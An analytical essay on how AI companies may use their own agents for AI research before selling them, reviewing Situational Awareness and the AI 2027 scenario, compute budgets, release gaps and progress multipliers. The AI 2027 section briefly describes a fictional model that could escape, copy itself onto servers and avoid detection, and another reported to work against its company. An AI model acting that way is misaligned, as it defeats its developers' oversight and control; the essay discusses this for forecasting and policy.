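# Internal deployment: using the first worker-level AI agents inside AI companies before the wider economy adopts them

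## What internal deployment is and which assumptions the argument needs

Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model it developed, whether or not it also sells the model. External deployment is making a model available to customers, partners or the public. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, do both at once with the same limited supply of chips.

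The difference becomes important with worker-level agents, AI systems that can take on a remote worker's assignments with ordinary supervision. A developer could sell such an agent to firms across the economy, or use it on AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce more capable AI models. Other firms would face adoption friction, which is anything other than the model's ability that delays useful work with it, such as missing permissions or worries about liability. Internal use may avoid much of this friction, and it produces a better agent. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a loop in which agents help human researchers develop a more capable system, which the company then uses as a better automated researcher.

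Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) both rely on this second route. If it works as they describe, AI progress could speed up sharply before ordinary firms made much use of the technology, and few people outside the company would be able to notice.

### Two definitions

Definitions of internal deployment differ on whether to include models that customers can also use. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively". They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for privileged tasks, whether or not customers can use it too. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's research, development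 or operational infrastructure. The paper lists AI R&D, machine learning engineering, the generation of training data, model evaluations, safety research and the upkeep of core systems.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows why the choice of definition matters. Charnock and colleagues quote a statement in which OpenAI disclosed that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. If the team used a version that customers could already buy, this was internal deployment under the privileged-task definition but not under the exclusive one, even though the agent was helping to produce its own successor. A reporting rule built on the exclusive definition would stop covering the agent on the day of release, while the agent carried on with the same work and the same permissions.

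The exclusive definition does capture a real problem, since outsiders find it hard to judge the abilities of a model they can't use, or the damage a thief could do with it. Charnock and colleagues call these "unreleased models" and treat their risks as related to those of internal deployment but distinct. That division seems better for a question about the speed of research, because a model does not become less useful to its developer's researchers when it goes on sale. Their definition is also narrower than the ordinary sense of "internal deployment" because it covers only privileged tasks. It excludes a company lawyer who uses the model to summarise contracts, but the argument about faster progress depends almost entirely on the privileged tasks.

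### From training to release

A developer trains a model in stages. The model gains general ability from a very large body of data in the first stage, which is usually the largest. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Staff can start using the model before training ends. For example, Anthropic's employees were already using Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, after a 24-hour window in which the company tested it for misaligned behaviour.

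Stix and colleagues point out that a company can, in principle, start using a model internally at any point in its safety work, even before it adds the safeguards meant for customers. Companies already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, but they don't release them to the public because people could misuse them. A company may give access only to its leadership, to selected teams or to all staff, and other AI systems may also use the model. Companies often release models externally in stages too, starting with testers or chosen partners, and some models never reach the general public.

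The release gap is the time between a model's first substantial internal use and its general release. Stix and colleagues found little public evidence on it in 2025. They reported that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and that an Anthropic employee had described a company model of May 2022 as equal to ChatGPT, which came out that November. Neither example shows what the company did with its model in the meantime. It could have spent the months on testing and safety training and got little research out of the model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on that point, concluding that developers often use new models to advance AI R&D before releasing them. It reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from frontier companies, government,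 academia and civil society.

### Where the compute goes

An AI developer uses compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, in four main ways. It does final training runs to produce the models it releases. It runs experiments to test research ideas, along with related work that generates artificial training data and trial models. It also runs its own agents and responds to customers' requests. Running a trained model, whether for the company or its customers, is called "inference".

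Final training runs get most of the public attention but, where usable figures exist, take a rather small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final runs behind released models. Two Chinese developers disclosed their spending when they listed their shares, and final runs took about 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. These are shares of money. The gap between final runs and experiments is probably smaller in actual computation, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Still, most of the research budget went to experiments to find out what works, and an automated researcher would spend its time on this work.

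The split between research and customers is closer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks AI trends, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference for its products, after R&D took the larger part in 2024. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI infers from press reports about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. Neither estimate separates out compute for the company's own agents, which would be the most useful figure for studying internal deployment. OpenAI has begun to publish some information on this. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) lists internal agent usage among the inputs to research and compares it with the cost of human labour.

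A developer cannot easily increase its total compute at short notice. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), which draws on the company's filings for its planned share offering. In the short run, then, most of the chip time a developer gives to research agents is time it cannot sell to customers. A developer can still buy some extra compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and this spending was one of the main reasons it made an operating loss.

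### Five assumptions

The claim that internal deployment will speed up AI progress, out of sight and ahead of the wider economy, combines five assumptions:

1. The developer has a better agent than anyone outside the company.
2. AI research suits agents, and adoption friction inside the developer is low.
3. The developer gives scarce compute to its own research rather than to customers.
4. The agents' work speeds up AI progress materially.
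5. Outsiders learn of all this late.

Each of these assumptions can fail while others hold. If outsiders hear of everything promptly, progress may still accelerate, but in public view. If the agents add little to the pace of research, the company's secret is worth little. If rivals' agents are just as good, research might speed up everywhere without giving any one developer a lead.

A company has some lead over outsiders whenever it uses a model before selling it, so the question is how large the lead is and how long it lasts. Releasing the model may not end the lead. Stix and colleagues note that safeguards often reduce a model's capability, and that an internal version may have fewer of them, as well as permissions over code, data and chips that no customer would get. A developer can also run its own agents for longer and on more compute than most customers would pay for, which lets the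 same model do more. It would count against the assumption if developers regularly released their best agents within days of the first serious internal use, on terms that gave customers about the same ability, or if a rival usually had an equally good agent on sale while the developer still withheld its own.

Toner and colleagues give two reasons why AI research suits agents. People who build a model know its strengths and weaknesses, and can shape tasks to suit it. AI research is also the work they know best, so they tend to develop and test new models with that work in mind. One company employee at the workshop was using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made by himself. This anecdote is impressive, but the task was well chosen. Research also includes choosing which ideas to pursue and making sense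 of surprising results, where it is much harder to specify the task or grade the answer. There would be reason to doubt the assumption if researchers with free access to strong agents still spent their days supplying missing context, waiting for approvals and checking output, much as employees of other firms do. The assumption would hold only in part if agents took over the engineering but made no progress on choosing what to try.

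Managers decide whether chips go to research or to customers, and they have reasons to go either way. Stix and colleagues think the gains from automating AI researchers, the scarcest and most valuable labour a developer has, could eventually far exceed the revenue from selling access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", the use of AI to improve AI, the core of the business plan. But customers pay for the next round of chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a little over twice its compute costs of $5.6 billion. If a developer had a strong research agent but kept rationing its own researchers' compute to serve paying customers, that would be evidence against the assumption.

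However, the compute a company devotes to R&D can grow very fast even as R&D's share of the total falls. That share fell at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the company's total capacity more than quadrupled over 2025, from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 1.7 million. Half of the later capacity is more than twice all of the earlier capacity. Outsiders cannot make even this comparison with confidence for Anthropic because, as Strauss and O'Reilly complain, its filing omits how much of the contracted capacity has arrived or is in use.

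The assumption about material acceleration is the one on which experts divide most sharply. Its natural measure is the progress multiplier: how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than they would without it. A multiplier of 1 means that the agents make no difference. The multiplier can stay low even when agents do a great deal, for a reason that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. Suppose agents speed up a fraction p of the research process by a factor s and leave the rest alone. The whole process then speeds up by

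speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do 80 per cent of the work (p) 10 times as fast (s), the whole process runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if they did that share instantly, the process would run only 5 times as fast, because the remaining fifth would take as long as before. That fifth could easily include waiting for experiments to finish or for chips, so the compute assumption affects this one.

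The formula holds p fixed, but much of the disagreement is about whether p will change. On the most explosive view that Toner and colleagues describe, a boost of perhaps 20 per cent helps researchers build agents that can take over more of the work, and the boost grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. In their "fizzle" variant, automation spreads in the same way, but each round of effort produces too little improvement to sustain the next, and capabilities level off. On another view, progress may be rapid but keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

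The clearest evidence against material acceleration would be a steady rate of algorithmic progress while agents took over more and more of the research. Some companies track one useful measure, the amount of compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of error. If that amount fell no faster after agents came into wide use than before, the multiplier would be close to 1, unless progress would otherwise have slowed. Toner and colleagues doubt that such data would settle the dispute soon. People who expect slow progress can explain good results by saying that agents have automated the easy tasks first, and people who expect fast progress can blame a visible bottleneck on poor software tools that will soon be fixed. Neither reply is unreasonable, so this assumption is harder to test than the other four.

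The last assumption is that outsiders would learn of the acceleration late. Toner and colleagues consider it possible that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. They suggest watching the gap between the models a developer uses and the models it sells, because a company that owes its lead to automated research has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer. Short release gaps, early disclosure of unreleased models, or regular access for independent testers would count against the assumption. But a short gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company could put a model on sale the day its researchers first got it without disclosing that the model now ran most of their experiments. To learn that in time, outsiders would need information about how the company uses the model,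 as well as access to the model itself.

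## Situational Awareness (2024): automating AI research first

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in *Situational Awareness* that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He thought that using them on AI research would be enough to set off such an explosion. He had worked at OpenAI, but he says he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, so the essay is not evidence of what any company planned. He also had a financial interest because he was an investor in AI, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

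*Situational Awareness* makes two arguments about adoption friction. First, firms would need to do little to prepare for a good enough agent. Second, AI progress could speed up even if most firms were slow to adopt the agent, because only a few companies do the research that matters.

### From chatbot to remote worker

In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner argues that the leading models of 2024 were already intelligent enough to do a good part of many people's jobs, but were held back by limits such as having no long-term memory and no access to most software. He calls removing such limits "unhobbling" and thinks three steps would turn a chatbot into a remote worker.

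The first step is onboarding. *Situational Awareness* compares GPT-4 to a bright new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has not read any of the company's documents or met the team. A model that could take in enough text at once could read the documents, message history and code, and would become useful much as a new employee does after a month.

The next step is longer thinking. Models reason by writing tokens (words or parts of words), and GPT-4 could use only a few hundred coherently. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a few hundred tokens equal a few minutes of thought and a few million equal months. To use millions, a model would have to learn to plan and to notice and correct its own errors. He guesses that a fairly small amount of extra training might be enough. In experiments with the board game Hex, a small model with more time to think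 matched a much larger one. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking might help about as much as 1,000 times more training compute.

The last step is using a computer as a person does, including joining video calls, sending messages and working in the company's own software. An agent with all three abilities would be a "drop-in remote worker". A company could introduce it to the team, give it a large project and leave it to work alone for the equivalent of weeks.

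Aschenbrenner expected the economic effects to come in something like a "sonic boom". Until the drop-in worker exists, firms have only intermediate models that can do parts of a job. To profit from them, a firm must change its workflows and build new infrastructure, tedious work that he calls "schlep". If developers remove the models' remaining limits and produce the drop-in worker before most firms finish this work, those firms could skip much of it, and the economic value of AI would jump.

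On this view, adoption friction falls because the agent gets better. That is plausible when the obstacle is missing context, since an agent that can read the files and question its colleagues needs less help. It is less plausible for liability or security review, because a capable agent with wide permissions can do more damage than a chatbot. Aschenbrenner partly accepts this, saying that regulation or social choices could easily slow AI adoption in law and medicine. The sonic boom also fits awkwardly with the idea that AI developers benefit first. If any firm can put the agent to work within weeks, the developer's low friction gives it little advantage once the agent is on sale.

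### One workplace is enough

In the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI only has to automate AI research, which avoids the problem of adoption friction. He is responding to critics, who often object that AI will struggle to automate everything and point to robotics or laboratory biology.

Aschenbrenner argues that AI research suits agents because people can do all of it on a computer. He describes the job as a loop in which a researcher reads the literature, thinks of an idea, writes an experiment to test it, interprets the result and begins again. Like Toner and colleagues after him, he expects researchers to shape models for the job they know best, and he adds that faster research gives their employer an edge over its rivals. The company would also have to onboard an agent only once, because it could then copy the trained agent as often as its chips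 allowed. Progress could accelerate inside one company even if law and medicine were slow to adopt agents, and the resulting systems could then solve the remaining problems in automating other jobs.

*Situational Awareness* says in a footnote that if AI research is easier to automate than biology, the intelligence explosion could come before any early misuse of AI in biology. Some people hope such misuse would alert the world before AI became far more dangerous.

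The argument is weakest in its claim that AI research is easy to automate. Aschenbrenner calls the job fairly straightforward and points out that some of the biggest advances were simple. One of them, the residual connection, adds a layer's input back to its output. But a simple idea can still be very hard to find. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose a recently published training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked AI models that had never seen the paper to invent a method as good, and let them run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the published method's improvement. The test covered only one method, and newer models may do better, but it suggests that agents in 2026 were further from doing a researcher's whole job than their coding ability would imply.

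### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner's best-known number is 100 million, the count of human researchers whose work the AI agents could match. It comes from a footnote in which he supposes that tens of millions of chips will be available by 2027, measured in equivalents of the A100, an Nvidia chip released in 2020. With 30 million chips, the calculation runs as follows:

1. An A100 costs about $1 an hour, so the chips provide $30 million worth of computing an hour.
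2. GPT-4 Turbo cost about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens. The chips can therefore produce about 1 trillion tokens an hour.
3. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour. Dividing 1 trillion by 6,000 gives 167 million people, which he rounds up to 200 million.
4. Half the chips go to experiments, which leaves 100 million.

Because the calculation only multiplies and divides, an input that is wrong by a factor of ten makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten. Aschenbrenner's estimate of the number of chips still looks realistic. An H100 does roughly three times the work of an A100, the unit he uses, so the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025 are about 5 million A100 equivalents. OpenAI's capacity has at least tripled in each of the last two years, and if it triples twice more it will reach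 about 45 million by the end of 2027. His price assumption is also cautious. He assumed that tokens from the best models would cost about the same in 2027 as in 2024, but GPT-5's output cost $10 per million tokens, a third of his figure.

The number of tokens that equal an hour of human work is much less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) makes a similar calculation using two conversions. One assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 30,000 tokens an hour. The other uses software tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had matched to the time people need to complete them. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person one hour. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, a person would need between two working days and four working weeks to think that many tokens.

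The choice of conversion changes his result enormously, even if everything else stays the same:

| Tokens per hour of human work | Basis | Researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Aschenbrenner's speed of thought | 83 million, before his rounding |
| 30,000 | Epoch AI's speed of thought | 17 million |
| 100,000 | GPT-5 on software tasks, low end | 5 million |
| 1,000,000 | GPT-5 on software tasks, high end | 500,000 |

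Epoch AI estimated 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million, based on OpenAI's computing capacity and usage in 2025. Its digital workers work eight hours a day and Aschenbrenner's work around the clock, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Epoch AI counts only work on tasks that AI can already do, and does not suggest that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

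Google's published figures show that a token count can mean little by itself. Google reported in *I/O 2026* (2026) that it was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 4.4 trillion an hour. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that by October the traffic through Google's programming interface alone had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 1.9 trillion an hour. Both hourly figures are above Aschenbrenner's 1 trillion. Dividing the larger one by 6,000 would give Google more than 700 million human-equivalents, but it plainly had nothing close to that. The total covers all the text that Google's models process, much of which they read rather than write. The Decoder argued in *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* that an earlier total mostly reflected computing effort, not practical value.

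Aschenbrenner's calculation also leaves no chips for customers, because half the chips run experiments and the other half run automated researchers. At his price of $1 an hour, 30 million chips provide about $260 billion worth of computing a year, and the company would sell none of it. Setting aside half the chips for customers would only halve the number of researchers. But customers and investors pay for the chips, and he does not explain why they would keep paying if the company used all the computing itself.

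Even an accurate count of workers would not show how fast research would progress. Half a million AI agents doing research would still far outnumber the people behind recent progress, whose number *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts somewhere between thousands and tens of thousands. But the agents would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, and the remaining ideas would get harder to find. Allowing for this, Aschenbrenner expects a millionfold increase in research effort to make progress only about ten times as fast. He thinks even that is conservative, because agents would choose their experiments better and make fewer mistakes in them.

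If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of research effort, a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in effort implies a power of one sixth. A workforce ten times smaller would then still make progress 6.8 times as fast. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true relationship. But it supports Aschenbrenner's remark that the exact numbers don't matter much, and it means that his case depends far more on whether agents can do the whole of a researcher's job than on how many there are.

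### Partial automation and the dates

Aschenbrenner concedes that automating most of an AI researcher's job would not be enough, because the part left to people would soon become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law implies. Economists use the same reasoning to explain why past automation did not make whole economies grow explosively. Aschenbrenner thinks their model is right, but says he is talking only about AI research, a small part of the economy where agents could eventually do everything. He admits that the last tenth of the job might be particularly hard to automate, and guesses that this would cause a delay of a couple of years.

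This leads him to a slower schedule. In 2026/27, an automated engineer with blind spots in other areas speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times. In 2027/28, automated researchers can do more than 90 per cent of the job, and progress is at least three times as fast. Full automation follows in 2028/29, with progress at least ten times as fast as before. The middle stage looks modest under Amdahl's law, because agents that did 90 per cent of the work would need to be only about four times as fast as people to triple the overall pace. But to raise the overall pace more than tenfold, they would also have to do some of the remaining 10 per cent, no matter how fast they were at the rest.

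At the end of 2026, his description of the first stage looks about right. OpenAI says that by September it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. He thought coding would advance faster than other skills, so the agents' weaknesses are not quite where he expected. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks that involved running models.

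The speed-up is harder to check. OpenAI believes agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warns the overall pace probably won't keep up with its figures for coding and experiments. This would be consistent with a progress multiplier of 1.5 or a much smaller one.

Ordinary firms still had no drop-in AI worker by late 2026. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models averaged 65 per cent in October. At that level, a manager would still have had to check the models' work and finish much of it.

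Aschenbrenner's main forecast was that by 2027 AI would be able to do basically any job that people can do remotely, though he stressed that the error bars were large. There is still a year to go, but his slower schedule currently looks more accurate. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects it to work under human supervision.

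## AI 2027: a company that keeps its best agents for itself

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds agents mainly to speed up its own research. It describes, month by month, what the company sells while its agents work on research, which Aschenbrenner did not do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and their co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

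AI 2027 is a guess, made concrete so that people can check it later. It put 2027 as the most likely single year for AI to match people at almost all mental work, though the median estimates behind it were somewhat later. It also gave a range for the pace of events in 2027, which could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. The story splits into two endings after October 2027. The part relevant to internal deployment is what OpenBrain does with its agents before then.

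### What OpenBrain uses and what it sells

Agent-1 codes well but needs careful management. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human research engineers, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at choosing research questions. Agent-3 codes better than any person, and Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research as a whole.

| Date in the story | Best agent in internal use | What OpenBrain sells | Progress multiplier |
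|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1, newly trained | Agent-0 | Not stated |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| Late 2026 | Improved Agent-1 | Agent-1 and the cheaper Agent-1-mini | About 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | No new model | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | No new model | 4 |
| June 2027 | Improved Agent-3 | No new model | 10 |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | Not stated |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | 25 |
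| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | 50 |

OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025 and sells it in early 2026, a gap of a few months at most. Later gaps are longer. OpenBrain still has not released Agent-2 in May 2027, and nothing in the later months suggests that it ever does. Customers wait six months, from January to July, for a model of similar quality. In the July chapter, "The Cheap Remote Worker", OpenBrain launches Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but costs a tenth as much and is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. By then OpenBrain has used the full Agent-3 for four months, and the full model is still not on sale in October. Agent-4 has no release date, and the public first hears of it through a leak.

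The real gaps would probably be less clear-cut. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that a company like OpenBrain would release models more often than every eight months, and that the story leaves out minor releases for brevity. The release gap is also harder to define by 2027 because OpenBrain retrains Agent-2 every day on new data, so an outside tester's findings would soon describe an old version.

### The progress multiplier

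*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines the progress multiplier more exactly. It compares two versions of the same company, neither of which can greatly expand its compute. One uses AI in its research as normal, and the other uses no AI model newer than 2024. If the second needs N weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the first makes in one week, the multiplier is N.

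The measure includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, so it describes the pace of the whole research process. It is relative to what people would achieve alone. If human researchers would halve the cost of training a certain model every year, a multiplier of 100 would mean that the cost halved every 3.65 days, but only for a few weeks or months. The agents would then reach the diminishing returns that people would have reached after 5 to 10 years.

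Kokotajlo and Lifland use the multiplier to turn estimates of human effort into dates. They guess that people working without AI help, with a fixed supply of chips, would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. With a multiplier that rises from 5 to 25 along the way, the same work takes about four months.

The multiplier is only 4 or 5 despite the size of the workforce. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders would do at 30 times their normal speed. The *Takeoff Forecast* supposes that such a workforce makes coding about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only 5 times as fast, because people still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

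Even a multiplier of 5 may be too high. Under Amdahl's law, making coding 100 times as fast would speed up research fivefold only if coding had taken up about 81 per cent of the process. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a company with almost unlimited coders would also gain in other ways, such as by changing how it divides its resources among projects. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario for general readers, gives some of the evidence in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra compute, and most said somewhat faster, which is as consistent with a multiplier of 1.5 as with 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since added a warning that their forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

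By June 2027 the multiplier is 10, so OpenBrain makes almost a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. This does not make AI progress as a whole ten times as fast. *AI 2027* assumes that better algorithms normally supply about half of progress and extra compute the other half. Only the algorithms speed up, while compute grows as before:

total speed-up = (½ × 10) + (½ × 1) = 5.5

The scenario rounds this to "about 5x". The same calculation gives an overall speed-up of 1.25 times for early 2026, 2.5 for March 2027 and 25.5 for September 2027. Gains from compute and gains from algorithms add together, so the slower of the two does not cap the total as a bottleneck would under Amdahl's law. But a shortage of chips for experiments still limits the speed-up in algorithmic progress. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, which makes them equivalent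 to about 15 million researchers, and they speed up algorithmic progress 50 times. Aschenbrenner expected only about a tenfold speed-up from 100 million, although he called that conservative. The two forecasts differ far more on how much an extra researcher speeds up progress than on whether companies will have plenty of them.

In June, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 per cent for experiments. The rest goes to training, generating data and serving customers. On these figures, OpenBrain could double its AI workforce by using another 6 per cent of its compute, but the new agents would have few chips on which to test their ideas. OpenBrain also still needs its human researchers, and progress would slow by half if it removed them.

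The multiplier also means that a release gap in months can understate a company's lead. If the multiplier is 3 in January and February 2027, 4 from March to May and 10 in June, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in the half-year when it releases nothing new as people alone would make in 28 months. With the steady growth of compute included, total progress is about 17 months' worth. These estimates are probably low, since the multiplier would rise gradually between the dates in the story. A six-month gap in 2026 would mean a much smaller lead, because OpenBrain's research was then only one and a half to two times as fast as it would have been with people alone.

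### Reasons to withhold and reasons to release

OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model is dangerous. Its safety team finds that, if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. It is also only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain could run thousands of copies at once. But the scenario puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks, and adds that OpenBrain really wants to focus on its own research. A footnote gives two more ordinary reasons. Further training is still improving Agent-2 a lot, so OpenBrain has no particular need to sell it yet, and companies often spend a few months testing a model before release.

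An outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenBrain is acting from caution or ambition, because either motive would lead it to keep the model off the market and cite the same test results. How the company uses the model internally would be more informative. If OpenBrain were mainly worried that Agent-2 might escape, it would presumably restrict its own use too. Instead it uses thousands of copies for research that will produce a more capable successor. *AI 2027* notes the irony in another footnote. Safety researchers had warned for years about models that could automate AI research, mainly because a company might use them internally and leave people unable to keep up. OpenBrain cites the same ability as a reason not to inform the public.

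Compute is another reason to hold models back. Alexander doubts that companies would release many new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather spend the resources on speeding it up. OpenBrain designs Agent-3-mini to need little compute, so that serving customers does not slow its internal work.

However, competition pushes OpenBrain to sell better models when customers could otherwise go elsewhere. It releases Agent-1 after several rivals' models have matched or overtaken Agent-0, and Agent-1-mini when others seem to be catching up again. It releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027, once other American companies are selling models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January.

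The length of the release gap depends largely on the company's lead. In the scenario, rivals are 3 to 9 months behind, so OpenBrain can withhold Agent-2 for half a year without losing its market. With a lead of one month, it would have to release much sooner or lose customers to a better product. It might still withhold the model if it valued faster research above sales, or if its rivals were also holding back their best models. Both seem possible, but the scenario does not depend on either.

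### Who knows about the agents

In January 2027, only a small group knows everything that Agent-2 can do. The group includes 200 OpenBrain staff, of whom 140 work on making models more capable and 10 on alignment, the effort to give models the goals their developers intend. It also includes 50 US government officials from the White House, the defence and energy departments, the cybersecurity agency and the government's AI Safety Institute. Chinese spies have been inside the company for years. In February, China steals Agent-2, which gives it a model that OpenBrain's own customers cannot use.

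America's allies learn much less. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, before deploying them, but it defined "deployment" as external deployment only. The agreement would have worked reasonably well in early 2026, when OpenBrain was selling its best model. Once OpenBrain stops selling its best model, it can keep that model from the institute without breaking the agreement, at the time when British officials would most need to know about it. The European Union is behind too, because OpenBrain has not released its best models there. Lawmakers who write rules for AI models also have to choose whether "deployment" includes internal use.

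Independent testers see Agent-3-mini one week before its release in July. In August the White House lets its closest intelligence allies use some copies of Agent-3 so that those allies will help in a conflict with China. The public learns about Agent-4 only in October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo arguing that the model is working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI.

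The secrecy is one of the less convincing parts of the story. By January every OpenBrain researcher is in effect managing a team of AI agents, so many people must have a fair idea of how good Agent-2 is, even without seeing the full test results. They also go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, so rumours would surely reach rivals and journalists well before October. But a regulator could not determine from rumours what the model could do, and rumours would not give anyone the authority to inspect it.

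For most people, the clearest sign of powerful AI would be its effect on jobs. In late 2026, Agent-1 and its imitators throw the market for junior programmers into turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. OpenBrain then withholds Agent-2 and Agent-3, so no other firm can use them. In May, the president's advisers see this as "some breathing room before any job loss". But it also means employment figures reflect only the models on sale, which by June are more than two years of ordinary algorithmic progress behind the best one. Companies nearly stop hiring programmers only after OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. A government that waited for unemployment to rise before acting would start about six months late, and research speeds up most sharply during those six months.

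Alexander concludes that if progress were this fast, there would be no time for safety laws or a popular campaign. Whether the AI was safe would depend on the company's leaders, its alignment team and perhaps its other employees, if enough of them objected. He suggests that companies publish "safety cases", detailed arguments that a system is safe, so that hundreds of people could check their plans instead of tens.

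### How the forecasts have changed

The dates in *AI 2027* come from a forecast of when the leading company will have a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario, defines this as developing one "internally", so outsiders might not know for months whether the forecast had come true.

Kokotajlo and Lifland soon moved their forecast dates later. A revision in May 2025 lengthened the timeline moderately, and another in July added 1.5 years to the median. At the end of 2025 they replaced the original model and adopted a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026)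 complained that some newspapers made substantial errors in reporting the changes.

The forecasters' organisation, the AI Futures Project, brought the dates forward again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April 2026. Kokotajlo's median became mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than either had expected. An update on 16 August shortened their timelines slightly. It also clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without any government slowing it down.

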